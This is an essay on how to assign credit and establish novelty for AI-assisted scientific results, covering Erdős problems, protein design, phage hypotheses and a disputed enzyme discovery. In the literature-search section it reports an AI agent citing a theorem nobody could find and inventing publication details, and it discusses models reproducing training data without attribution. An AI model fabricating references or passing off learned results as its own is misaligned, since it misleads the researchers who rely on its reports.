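A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law: the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the orbital period.

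David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the hard part was choosing the data and variables, and that people had done this for BACON. Kepler had spent years on other ideas, such as fitting the orbits around nested regular solids, and he had to work out which quantities belonged together. BACON was given two clean columns of data, so it did not have to determine whether a planet's size or brightness mattered.

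A 1990 experiment by Yulin Qin and Simon gives this objection some support. They gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers were, and four found the law. Qin and Simon saw this as evidence that people search for formulas much as BACON does. But it also suggests that the search is fairly easy once someone else has made the table.

BACON's developers replied, in effect, that they had only set out to model one part of discovery. BACON went from data to laws, and they wrote other programs for other kinds of scientific reasoning. Langley later listed five steps at which developers and users can influence a discovery program, including formulating the problem and engineering its representation, and he recommended intervening this way as the best use of these programs. This is a good answer if people also limit what they claim for BACON. It found the formula that fits the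 table, but saying that "BACON discovered Kepler's third law" also credits it with making the table.

### Two recent systems

In AlphaEvolve, people write an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions, and usually provide some starting code. Language models then write changes to the code, the evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the basis for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which dates from 1969. tarun360 argues that the developers used their knowledge of the system to pick problems it was likely to solve. That is a good reason not to treat its successes as typical. But an evaluator that ranks 48 multiplications above 49 doesn't show how to reach 48, and nobody knew a 48-multiplication method that could have been built in. The people involved therefore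 deserve credit for making the problem searchable, and AlphaEvolve deserves credit for the method it found.

The protein runs are harder to judge. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to chosen targets, a common early step in developing drugs. Outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs and found that 354 attached to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of a model's designs attached, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical.

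Anthropic says Claude worked autonomously after receiving the prompt, with no further scientific, technical or operational guidance. People only approved requests such as network access, kept the infrastructure running and ordered the laboratory tests. The inventory shows how much was already in place before the run began.

| Item | AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Claude's protein designs |
|---|---|---|
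| Problem choice | People chose it, with outside mathematicians advising on the wider set of problems | Anthropic chose the targets, mostly from standard benchmarks |
| Representation | People recast it as continuous optimisation | Anthropic asked for 30 designs per target. Claude decided where on each target to attach them |
| Scoring function | People wrote the evaluator | Claude screened its designs with existing models, and laboratories tested them afterwards |
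| Worked examples | Starting code | A collection of papers and other resources |
| Tools | Standard numerical optimisation | Specialist models for designing proteins and predicting their shape |
| Prompt | A description of the task, with earlier programs and their scores | Roughly 30,000 tokens |
| Compute budget | Google DeepMind decided how long to search | Up to 12,500 hours on high-end chips for a session covering many targets, or 2,500 for each target on its own |

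A prompt of 30,000 tokens is roughly 20,000 words, enough to hold a lot of expertise. Anthropic has published the prompt but does not name its author, so nobody can credit that person. A reader could mark each instruction as a goal, a general method or advice about a particular target. General methods would show that an expert had helped to design the whole campaign, but advice about one target would do far more to weaken the claim that Claude designed that protein by itself.

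A short prompt can specify a whole method if the method already has a name, so prompt length alone is a poor guide to the human choices behind a run. In the same post, Anthropic describes Claude analysing raw data from a chemical sample after a two-sentence prompt. The prompt listed the standard processing steps in order, starting with "FT, phase, baseline-correct" (FT stands for Fourier transform).

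People also chose the compute and session settings, which affected the results. One of the models, Mythos Preview, succeeded with 26.7% of its designs when it worked on many targets in one session, and with 35.1% when each target had its own sessions. The separate sessions had more than twice as much chip time available per target, so the figures don't show whether the extra focus or the extra computing helped.

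The setup can't explain every result, because the models sometimes performed differently on the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 designed working proteins against TNFα, an inflammation signal that several expert groups had struggled with, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic doesn't know why. Chance may be part of it, but a prompt that contained the answer should have helped both models.

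### Human scientists inherit things too

A fair objection to this accounting is that human scientists also inherit their problems, methods and instruments, and nobody gives them less credit for it. Kepler relied on Tycho Brahe's observations and still gets the credit for his laws. Lenat made a similar point about AM. He called its heuristics "compiled hindsight" from mathematicians, but noted that universities try to teach students the same ones.

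Inherited setup should not reduce credit when it is general and others had it too. Every entrant in the 1981 tournament could read the rulebooks, and other protein designers can use the public models that Claude used. If many people have the same setup and only one gets the result, the setup doesn't explain the difference.

An AI system should get less credit when someone shaped the setup around the answer. The people who prepared BACON's table already knew Kepler's law, so they knew which two columns to include. Scientists apply the same standard to each other. If a supervisor gives a student the problem, the method and a shortlist of three compounds, the student gets credit for making the compound, but the supervisor gets credit for the idea.

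People sometimes tailor a setup to a problem without knowing the answer. Those who recast matrix multiplication as an optimisation problem did not know that 48 multiplications were possible. They deserve credit for that contribution, and crediting them doesn't diminish AlphaEvolve's search. An announcement therefore shouldn't say that the system did the whole job.

Readers who want evidence about what AI can do need a stricter standard. Lisp was available to any programmer, so AM deserves no less credit for using it. But AM's results were poor evidence that it could make discoveries in other fields, as Lenat learned when he tried the same approach on heuristics.

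The chemist's overnight filter takes very little credit away from the agent, because the problem with sulphides is well known in her field. If she had instead restricted the search to one unusual family of compounds after hearing about it from the Warsaw group, much of the credit for the idea would belong to that group, even though the log would look just as empty.

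## Checking whether the result was already known

Suppose a paper from 1974 describes the chemist's compound and reports that it conducts lithium ions. Whoever wrote that paper discovered the compound, even if the chemist, her student and the model had never come across the paper. Nobody can learn this from her log, however complete it is, because the paper played no visible part in the project, so somebody has to search the literature for it.

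Verifying a result doesn't show that it is new. Jiang and colleagues stress that a proof can pass Lean's checks without making a new contribution. Similarly, a laboratory measurement can confirm that a compound conducts without showing that nobody had made it before.

### Four possible outcomes

A search for earlier work can end in four ways, and each supports a different kind of credit.

| Outcome | Criteria | Credit it supports |
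|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from the literature | An earlier source contains the result, and the system took it from there | The earlier authors get credit for the result. Whoever found the source gets credit for finding it |
| Rediscovered | An earlier source contains the result, but the system reached it without copying | The earlier authors keep priority. The match is evidence of what the AI can do |
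| New, by known methods | Nobody can find the result in earlier work, but specialists recognise the approach | Priority for the result. The people who developed the approach get credit for that |
| New in its central idea | Nobody can find the result in earlier work, and the decisive step is one that specialists had not made on this kind of problem | Priority for the result and for the idea |

Retrieval and rediscovery differ only in how the system reached the known result. The system retrieved the result if the log shows that it opened the earlier paper and used the answer, and rediscovered it if the paper could not have reached the system through search, prompts or training. Often nobody can tell which happened, and the accurate label is then "already known, route unclear".

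Specialists have to distinguish the third outcome from the fourth. Erdős problem 652, which concerns the number of different distances between points in a plane, is an easy case. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved it by applying a published theorem almost directly. GPT-5.2 Pro also solved it using a different published theorem. Both solutions, like the proof of problem 728, are new but use known methods, and much of the credit belongs to the people who proved the two theorems.

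The unit distance conjecture is the best example of the fourth outcome. Mathematicians had generally believed Erdős's claim since 1946. OpenAI's model found a counterexample using existing tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), nobody had successfully applied those tools to the problem before. Bloom and three other mathematicians later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. When other people can use the same step to solve different problems, they have good reason to call it an idea and not just a trick.

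Some results fall between these categories. After somebody announced an AI solution to problem 281, people found an earlier solution that uses a different argument. The AI system therefore has no claim to the result, but it may deserve credit for the new proof.

### The ten problems GPT-5 had looked up

In October 2025, several OpenAI employees confused the first outcome with the last two. The mathematician Mark Sellke had posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made "significant partial progress" on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts.

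Bloom, who runs the Erdős site, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the Erdős problems. *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math* (Ha, 2025) reports Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

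Much of the trouble came from the word "found", which can mean either working out a solution or looking one up. Weil's readers naturally assumed the first. The Decoder points out that Sébastien Bubeck also wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions", although he knew it had looked them up.

Some critics then erred in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But according to Bloom, the model had supplied references. The claim that the problems were unsolved came from Weil.

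Finding those references was useful. Sellke and his colleague Mehtaab Sawhney later gave a more careful account of the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), crediting the model with finding published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten others. They explain that Erdős's problems are scattered across many disorganised sources, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. Before this episode, between January 2024 and August 2025, Bloom had changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved", some of them years after the solution appeared.

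A forgotten paper can be hard to connect to a problem, especially if its authors used different terms or had never heard of the question. Whoever makes the connection deserves credit for it. A fair announcement would have been "GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open", followed by the names of the people who had solved them.

### What happened to 700 open problems

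Aletheia's run on Bloom's list gives some idea of how often an apparent solution turns out to be already known. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the agent attempted all 700 problems then marked as open on the list.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's own check passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
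| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that nobody has found in earlier literature | 4 |

Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct but answered the wrong question, most often because the agent had not been given the definitions used on Bloom's site. In other cases the site or Erdős himself had stated the problem badly.

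That left 13 meaningful answers, nine of which were already in the literature. For five of these, Aletheia had identified the published solution. For the other four, it produced a solution that people later found in the literature. The remaining four answers were new, but two of them settled only one part of a multi-part problem.

The claim "AI solves 13 open problems" would have matched the labels on Bloom's site but been wrong about nine of the problems. The team had at one point counted nine solutions as new. That number fell as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and finally published, and Feng and colleagues say none of the reductions came from errors in the mathematics. Checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems took them longer than any other part of the project.

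They add that human mathematicians very rarely duplicate earlier work in this way. They attribute the difference to the AI's solutions being so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. The answer to problem 1089, for example, is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. If they are right, the problems Aletheia could solve were also the ones most likely to have been answered already. The proportion of solutions that were already known may well be lower for the stronger systems of late 2026, which have solved problems that many specialists had attempted.

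### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce something it learned in training without attribution, a form of leakage they call "subconscious plagiarism". They read the agent's logs for all four apparent rediscoveries and found no sign that it had taken the answer directly from the earlier solution, but the logs can't rule out training as the source.

The evidence is much stronger for some of these problems than for others. On problem 1089, the agent never mentioned the Bannais' 1981 paper but repeatedly referred to its 1983 sequel, which has almost the same authors and title. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely plagiarism from training data.

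For Problem 935, by contrast, there is good evidence that Aletheia rediscovered its construction, although the construction uses facts that specialists know well. Wouter van Doorn, an active member of Bloom's forum, had posted the same construction in a comment about another problem on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before the run began. The base model's training data ended before that date, and the log shows that the agent never opened the page. Van Doorn noticed the match only after the results came out, and the team then reclassified the problem. This probably explains why Google DeepMind's other paper on Aletheia lists 935 in two different ways.

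A source that appeared after the model's cutoff date can't have been in the training data that the cutoff covers, so the model could have seen it only through later training, prompts or search.

### Erdős problem 397

Sometimes the precedent is outside the research literature. In Problem 397, Erdős asked whether a product of central binomial coefficients can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. The central binomial coefficient C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m.

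Aletheia found a recipe that gives infinitely many. For any whole number k from 3 upwards, take m to be k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 on one side, and k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1 on the other. When k is 3, this gives:

C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49)

The equation is easy to check. The first two numbers on the left are 20 and 70, and the first two on the right are 6 and 924. C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49), so the left side equals 20 × 70 × 3.96 × C(98, 49), or 5,544 × C(98, 49). The right side equals 6 × 924 × C(98, 49), which is also 5,544 × C(98, 49).

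GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same counterexample. People then noticed that Chinese students had faced essentially the same problem in 2012. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* identifies it as Problem 3 on the first day of a selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad team. In an online discussion of the test, one person had called it "too easy".

The agreement between Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro is weak evidence that both worked the answer out, because both could have learned it from the same solution to a 2012 olympiad test. Whoever set the test had the answer more than a decade before either system. Google DeepMind could use its logs to prove that Aletheia found the answer before GPT-5.2 Pro, but Feng and colleagues were content to give up the claim to priority.

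### The co-scientist and the phage tails

In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system of several agents that proposes hypotheses, produced the best-known example of an AI hypothesis matching unpublished work. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Pieces of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs can make their own capsids but need a phage's tail to get into a new cell. Most tails fit only certain bacteria, yet cf-PICIs turn up in many species, which raises the question of how they spread so widely.

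Penadés's group had already found, but not yet published, that cf-PICIs can use tails from different phages and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria. The experiment was therefore a test of rediscovery from the start. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés says the group realised it had to give the system questions that the researchers had already explored.

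The researchers gave the system the question in a short prompt, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Penadés was so astonished that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research. Google said it did not. Unpublished work might still reach a model in other ways, but published work already accounts for much of the match.

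In 2023 the group had published a paper about how cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread in nature, and the system received that paper. At the time, the researchers thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that cf-PICIs also pick up tails floating outside cells. The first half of the answer was therefore public, and the system only had to work out the second half.

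Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), who ran the test, call it remarkable in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the top hypothesis matched a mechanism that had taken years to establish. A later paper from the project, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, states that the system worked independently and with "only minimal background information". That may be a fair description of the prompt, but it is misleading about a run that included the 2023 paper.

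Critics replied that the system had everything it needed and may have overlooked the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés partly agrees, saying that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together.

His description seems right. The system retrieved the idea of stolen tails and rediscovered their wider use. Combining published findings is a useful ability, and many human discoveries began that way. But the question made the answer easier to find. Someone who knows that cf-PICIs steal tails, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter, needs only a short inference to explain how they reach so many species.

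Comparing the system's two days with the researchers' ten years is also unfair to them. They spent the decade working out what to ask and running experiments, while the system started with a finished question. It could skip the experiments because Penadés's group had already done them. His group has priority for the mechanism. Any of the system's other hypotheses that hold up could be new.

Some later accounts reverse the order of events. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* presents the case as an example of "end-to-end discovery", in which an AI produced a hypothesis and experiments then validated it. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says that researchers have "since" demonstrated the hypothesis experimentally. Readers of either account would think the AI made the discovery and the laboratory confirmed it. Checking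 the dates of the experiments would have prevented the mistake.

Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* quotes an early BBC report that the hypothesis "had not been published anywhere else". The complete hypothesis was unpublished, but its main part had been published two years earlier, which a reader would not guess from the quotation.

### How to search for earlier work

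A search should start with several versions of the result, because the earlier author may have asked a different question. In problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. The Bannais studied how many points a set can have if there are at most s different distances. When s is n − 1, Erdős's number is exactly one more than the Bannais' maximum, but a search for Erdős's wording could easily miss their work. It helps to search for the general case, special cases, the reverse of the question and older names for the same objects. The chemist should search for her compound by formula, crystal structure and mineral name, because somebody may have made it decades ago for its colour and never measured its conductivity.

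The method needs a separate search. Van Doorn's construction for problem 935, for example, was on the same website as the problem, but under a different number.

Older literature matters even when the question is recent. In 1977, Erdős and Donald Newman published what was needed to answer problem 333, which Erdős posed later. Feng and colleagues also mention problem 707, to which Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before anyone posed it. Searching journals isn't enough, either, since the answer to problem 705 was in a doctoral thesis and most of the answer to 659 was in a 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer. Searches in other languages should use the terms specialists in those languages use, since a literal translation may miss them. The chemist might need help with Russian journals and Japanese patents.

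AI systems are good at finding earlier results in the literature. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own, problem 333. Aletheia had found the solution in a 1977 paper earlier that month, so the Google DeepMind team could correct the claim within hours. Barreto asked everyone on the forum to put more effort into literature search and, Quanta Magazine reports, admitted that he had "fallen for this twice".

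People still have to open every reference. Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that Feng and colleagues could not find, and it invented publication details for an unpublished manuscript. It is also sensible to search in a new session and ask where the problem has been solved, so that the prompt doesn't presuppose that it is open.

The next step is to ask specialists, starting with those who wrote the closest papers, because they know results that were never written down. Asking whether they have seen the result before helps establish whether it is new. Asking whether they would have tried the same approach helps establish whether the central idea is new.

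The record of the search should give its date, the databases, phrases and languages used, the people consulted and the closest earlier work. It should also give the date of the AI's output and the model's training cutoff. These dates matter when two groups announce the same result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says that days after OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. OpenAI's proof was already public by then, so outsiders need the dates and search records of Anthropic's run to judge whether the second disproof was independent.

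### Why an empty search never proves novelty

One earlier paper is enough to show that a result isn't new, but no search can cover every paper, thesis, notebook and exam. A search that finds nothing only makes an earlier source less likely, and how much less depends on how good the search was and how common such sources are.

The figures from Aletheia's run allow a rough estimate. Suppose nine of another 13 meaningful answers are already known, and a search finds 80% of the earlier sources. It would catch about seven of the nine, leaving six results that look new, of which two, or about a third, are not. A second search that found 80% of the remaining sources would reduce this share to about 8%, but a search of the same English-language databases would probably find fewer because it would miss many of the same sources as the first.

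Even these figures may overstate how many solutions were new. Feng and colleagues treat their own count as an upper bound. They think people may well have found all of these solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, without considering them important enough to publish.

A literature search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a result is new when many people would have noticed an earlier one. Mathematicians had worked on the unit distance conjecture for decades and mostly believed it, so an earlier disproof would have been big news. Few people would have noticed a solution to problem 1089, and an earlier one apparently went unnoticed.

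| Erdős problem | Earlier source | Time until somebody publicly noted the match |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | Paper by Erdős and Newman, 1977 | About 48 years |
| 1089 | Remark in a paper by the Bannais, 1981 | More than 40 years |
| 397 | Chinese selection test, 2012 | About 14 years |
| 659 | Blog post with most of the answer, 2014 | More than 10 years |
| 935 | Forum comment, November 2025 | About 11 weeks |

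The mistaken claims of novelty did not last nearly as long. Bloom corrected Weil almost at once, the claim about problem 333 lasted a few hours, and those about 397 and 935 lasted weeks at most. But these problems have a public list and a forum with many members who enjoy catching mistakes. A false claim about an obscure compound could stand for decades, because the few people who would recognise the compound may never read the announcement.

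A claimant should write "We found no earlier solution as of 7 October 2026" and attach the search record, rather than write "this result is new". Readers can check the dated statement against the record, and it will still be true if somebody later finds an earlier solution, although the credit would then have to change.

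## Checking whether unpublished human work reached the model

Mario Rodríguez Mestre had not published his work on an unusual family of viral enzymes, so a literature search would not have found it. But he says he had shared drafts of it with Claude, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a system built around the same enzymes. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether his drafts influenced the discovery.

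### The enzymes and the array

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria use some of them to defend against phages, and some phages carry their own. Anthropic gave the name ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases, to a system found in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. The system has three parts: a gene for the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene for a protein of unknown function, and an array, which is a stretch of DNA where a short sequence recurs 3 to 21 times, about every 200 letters.

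The array is the part that resembles CRISPR. Bacteria copy a CRISPR array into short RNAs, which guide a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that ART arrays have none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

The array produces RNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes how Anthropic's team went back to a 2022 experiment on the phage SA1 and found many short RNAs from the array. When the team put the array into the bacterium *E. coli*, short RNAs appeared again.

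In September nobody had publicly shown that the enzyme worked. Two months later, Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) reported that scientists at Ginkgo Cloud Lab, which runs experiments to order, had found that several of the predicted enzymes are reverse transcriptases. The blogger works for Ginkgo and is promoting its service, but anyone with about $14,000 can order the same tests. Ginkgo's scientists deserve credit for verifying the enzymes, but that doesn't change who found the system.

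### The search and its figures

Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* repeats the rounded figures from Anthropic's announcement. Constantin gives more exact figures from the preprint, which has not been peer reviewed.

| | Announcement | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 950 | 949 sessions |
| Time | About 21 hours | 21.5 hours |
| Text processed | About 210 million tokens | 215.6 million tokens |
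| Enzymes collected | More than 200,000 | About 200,000 clusters |
| Candidates | About 3,500 systems | 3,564 families of possible partners |
| Reports for people to read | 20 | 19 |

Rounding 19 up to 20 is harmless, but two of the labels can mislead. The 949 sessions were parts of one search, not independent attempts, because in each task one agent did the work and another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The 3,500 candidates, which Scripps News describes as enzymes, were families of genes that might work with the enzymes.

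The narrowing from 200,000 to 19 also reveals little about how Claude found the array. According to Constantin, ART came from a side investigation. One agent had opened the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and noted that a repeating pattern was visible "by eye". After that, the agent worked out how many copies there were and how far apart they stood, checked whether any known system looked similar, and went through earlier papers. The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, cites the session transcripts as evidence that this is what happened.

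### What people supplied

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an autonomous discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". People supplied at least five things:

- a research brief, which asked for new reverse transcriptase systems
- five examples of reverse transcriptases
- a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins
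- the decision to take ART into the laboratory after reading the agents' reports
- all of the laboratory work

The five examples appear in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a reprinted New York Times article, which adds that the scientists did not describe their exact prompts. The wording matters because, as Yoon and colleagues note, bacteria often make a reverse transcriptase together with a partner protein and RNAs from neighbouring DNA. If the brief included that textbook knowledge, it directed the agents to the region where the array turned out to be.

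### Mestre's account and Anthropic's reply

Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. He consulted briefly for ReNegade Therapeutics, which filed a patent in 2023 on reverse transcriptases, including his, and named him as a co-inventor. In Copenhagen he and his colleagues studied the enzymes further and nicknamed them "jumbotrons".

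He also used Claude for much of his work. He gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons, and his colleagues uploaded further details. When the announcement came out, he recognised the system and told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding."

Anthropic replied on 27 September that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

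The argument is easier to follow once the dates are in order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two others publish the genome of the jumbo phage MarsHill, including the enzyme |
| 2022 | Mestre finds the enzymes. Other researchers publish the SA1 data |
| 2023 | ReNegade files its patent |
| By September 2025 | Mestre's group knows about the repeats, by his account |
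| Spring 2026 | Anthropic forms its biology group |
| 23 September 2026 | Anthropic announces ART and posts the preprint on its own site |
| 11 October 2026 | The preprint appears on bioRxiv, a public repository, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) |
| 18 November 2026 | Omics! Omics! reports Ginkgo's tests |

### Who knew first

Mestre very probably knew about the system before Anthropic did. The New York Times reviewed Slack messages, figures and other material documenting his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that his group had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. Anthropic did not dispute this in its reply, which concerned only published work.

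The evidence is stronger for the enzymes than for the repeats because the patent filing gives the enzymes a public date, while the date for the repeats depends on private files and Mestre's word. An independent biologist could settle the matter by comparing those files with the preprint, if Mestre allowed it.

He was not the first to find the enzyme, though. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that the 2021 paper on MarsHill had already described a reverse transcriptase and a non-coding region next to it.

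### Who published first

As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic was first to publish the complete system. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports, based on the preprint, that the MarsHill paper proposed an RNA associated with the enzyme but did not mention the repeats or the partner gene. The enzyme was publicly known by 2023, when a paper on another phage noted that every giant *Staphylococcus* phage its authors had analysed carried a reverse transcriptase.

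The patent filing needs checking because it should have been public before Anthropic's search began. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. This one probably covers only the enzymes, because Mestre dates his knowledge of the repeats to "more than one year ago" and not to 2023. If it does describe the repeats, Anthropic was not the first to publish them, and Claude could have learned about them from the published application.

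So Mestre has a good claim to have reached the result first, and Anthropic has a good claim to have published it first. Both claims can be true even if neither learned anything from the other.

### Did one influence the other?

Nobody has shown that unpublished human work reached the model. Mestre says he can't demonstrate that Anthropic took his work, and he doesn't claim that it did so deliberately, but he has given several reasons for suspicion.

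One is that jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence, so he doubts that agents could have found them so fast. An experiment in the preprint weakens this point. According to Infobae, Anthropic gave seven of its models the relevant sequences and asked them to describe the system. With the DNA pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. When the same DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of its attempts it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. A good model can therefore recognise the array easily once it is looking at it, but getting to that point is hard, so it is useful to ask what led one agent to read that stretch of DNA.

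If Claude had learned from training where to look, it should have found the array fairly often, but ten reruns of the search all failed to find it. This is evidence against leakage through training, though it doesn't rule it out.

Mestre was also struck that Anthropic used the 2022 data, which his group had analysed a year earlier and discussed with Claude. Anthropic's scientists say the AI retrieved the data by itself. The data were public, and anyone asking whether a *Staphylococcus* jumbo phage makes these RNAs had good reason to use them. The overlap would be much stronger evidence that the group's work reached the model if both analyses shared an arbitrary choice, such as the same unusual cut-off, or the same mistake.

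There is also some evidence that other people could have come up with the idea. Infobae reports that in the same week as the announcement, a team that included Stanford researchers posted a preprint on similar arrays beside a different family of enzymes. The team had used a model trained only on DNA, so its training data could not have included anyone's dissertation.

Mestre himself thinks leakage through training is the less likely explanation. He finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's reply does not address that possibility. Publishing the prompts and naming the five example enzymes would do much to address it.

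### How unpublished work can get in

Five routes are worth checking, and a company can truthfully deny one while another remains open.

| Route | What it would look like here | Test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Claude learned from Mestre's drafts | Cut-off dates, a search of the training data, memorisation probes | Anthropic. Outsiders can run the probes if they have access to the model |
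| Prompts | The brief or an example enzyme pointed towards jumbo phages | Read the complete prompts and setup files | Anthropic, or anyone once it publishes them |
| Live search | An agent opened a page about jumbotrons | The log of retrieved documents | Anthropic |
| Staff access | An employee read Mestre's chats | Access logs for his account | Anthropic |
| Rumour | A scientist heard about the repeats from a colleague | Messages and notes from before the run, and interviews | Anthropic's staff and Mestre's contacts |

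The possibility that news of unpublished work spread by word of mouth deserves more attention than it has had. Shipman says that many people in the field know about these systems, and Anthropic's biologists come from the same field. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin counts four senior molecular biologists among the preprint's six authors, and Yoon used to work in Jennifer Doudna's laboratory. Nobody has reported that any of them had heard of jumbotrons, but a conversation at a conference would not appear in Claude's training data or in the logs of Mestre's account.

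### What each test can show

The easiest test is to compare the cut-off date of each round of training with the dates of Mestre's uploads, much as Feng and colleagues did with the forum comment on Erdős problem 935. His uploads were spread over about three years, so a cut-off date might rule out the latest drafts as training data but not the early ones.

A search of the training data is much stronger, but only the company can run it or let someone else do so. It should look for long phrases from the drafts and for distinctive combinations of words. "Jumbotron" alone would mostly bring up giant screens in sports stadiums, so the search should look for it near "reverse transcriptase". The DNA sequences are no use here, because they were in public databases anyway. If the search finds nothing, copied text is unlikely, but the search can miss a paraphrase, a translation or training material that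 another model wrote after reading the chats.

Memorisation probes test the model instead of the data. Suppose the chemist fears that a model was trained on her drafts. She picks fifty arbitrary details that she typed into it and fifty equally guessable ones that never left her notebook, then asks the model to complete sentences containing them, with search switched off. If it gets 12 of the first fifty right and 11 of the second, she has no sign of leakage. If it gets 30 and 11, the difference is unlikely to be chance. She needs the notebook details for comparison because a good model will guess some details correctly.

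Mestre could run such a probe, but he would have to use the version of Claude that did the search, because later versions may have been trained on newspaper coverage of jumbotrons. He would also have to type unpublished details into a product he no longer trusts. A negative result would be only weak evidence that the unpublished work didn't reach the model, because a model can learn an idea without being able to reproduce the sentence it came from.

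Access logs can show which documents an agent opened and which employees viewed an account. A clean log only clears the routes it covers.

A negative result is stronger evidence against a leak when the test is more likely to catch one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the drafts reached the model through training. If a probe that would catch 30% of leaks finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 15%. If a data search that would catch 90% finds nothing, the chance falls from 20% to about 2%.

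Most of these tests need evidence from both sides, and neither side wants to share it. An independent auditor could receive Mestre's dated drafts and chat records in confidence, along with Anthropic's training records, prompts, logs and internal messages, and publish the findings but not the documents. Such an audit would also help in cases like the dispute over Buckmaster's Codex sessions. An audit can only cover what the company hands over, so the auditor should be free to choose which records to inspect.

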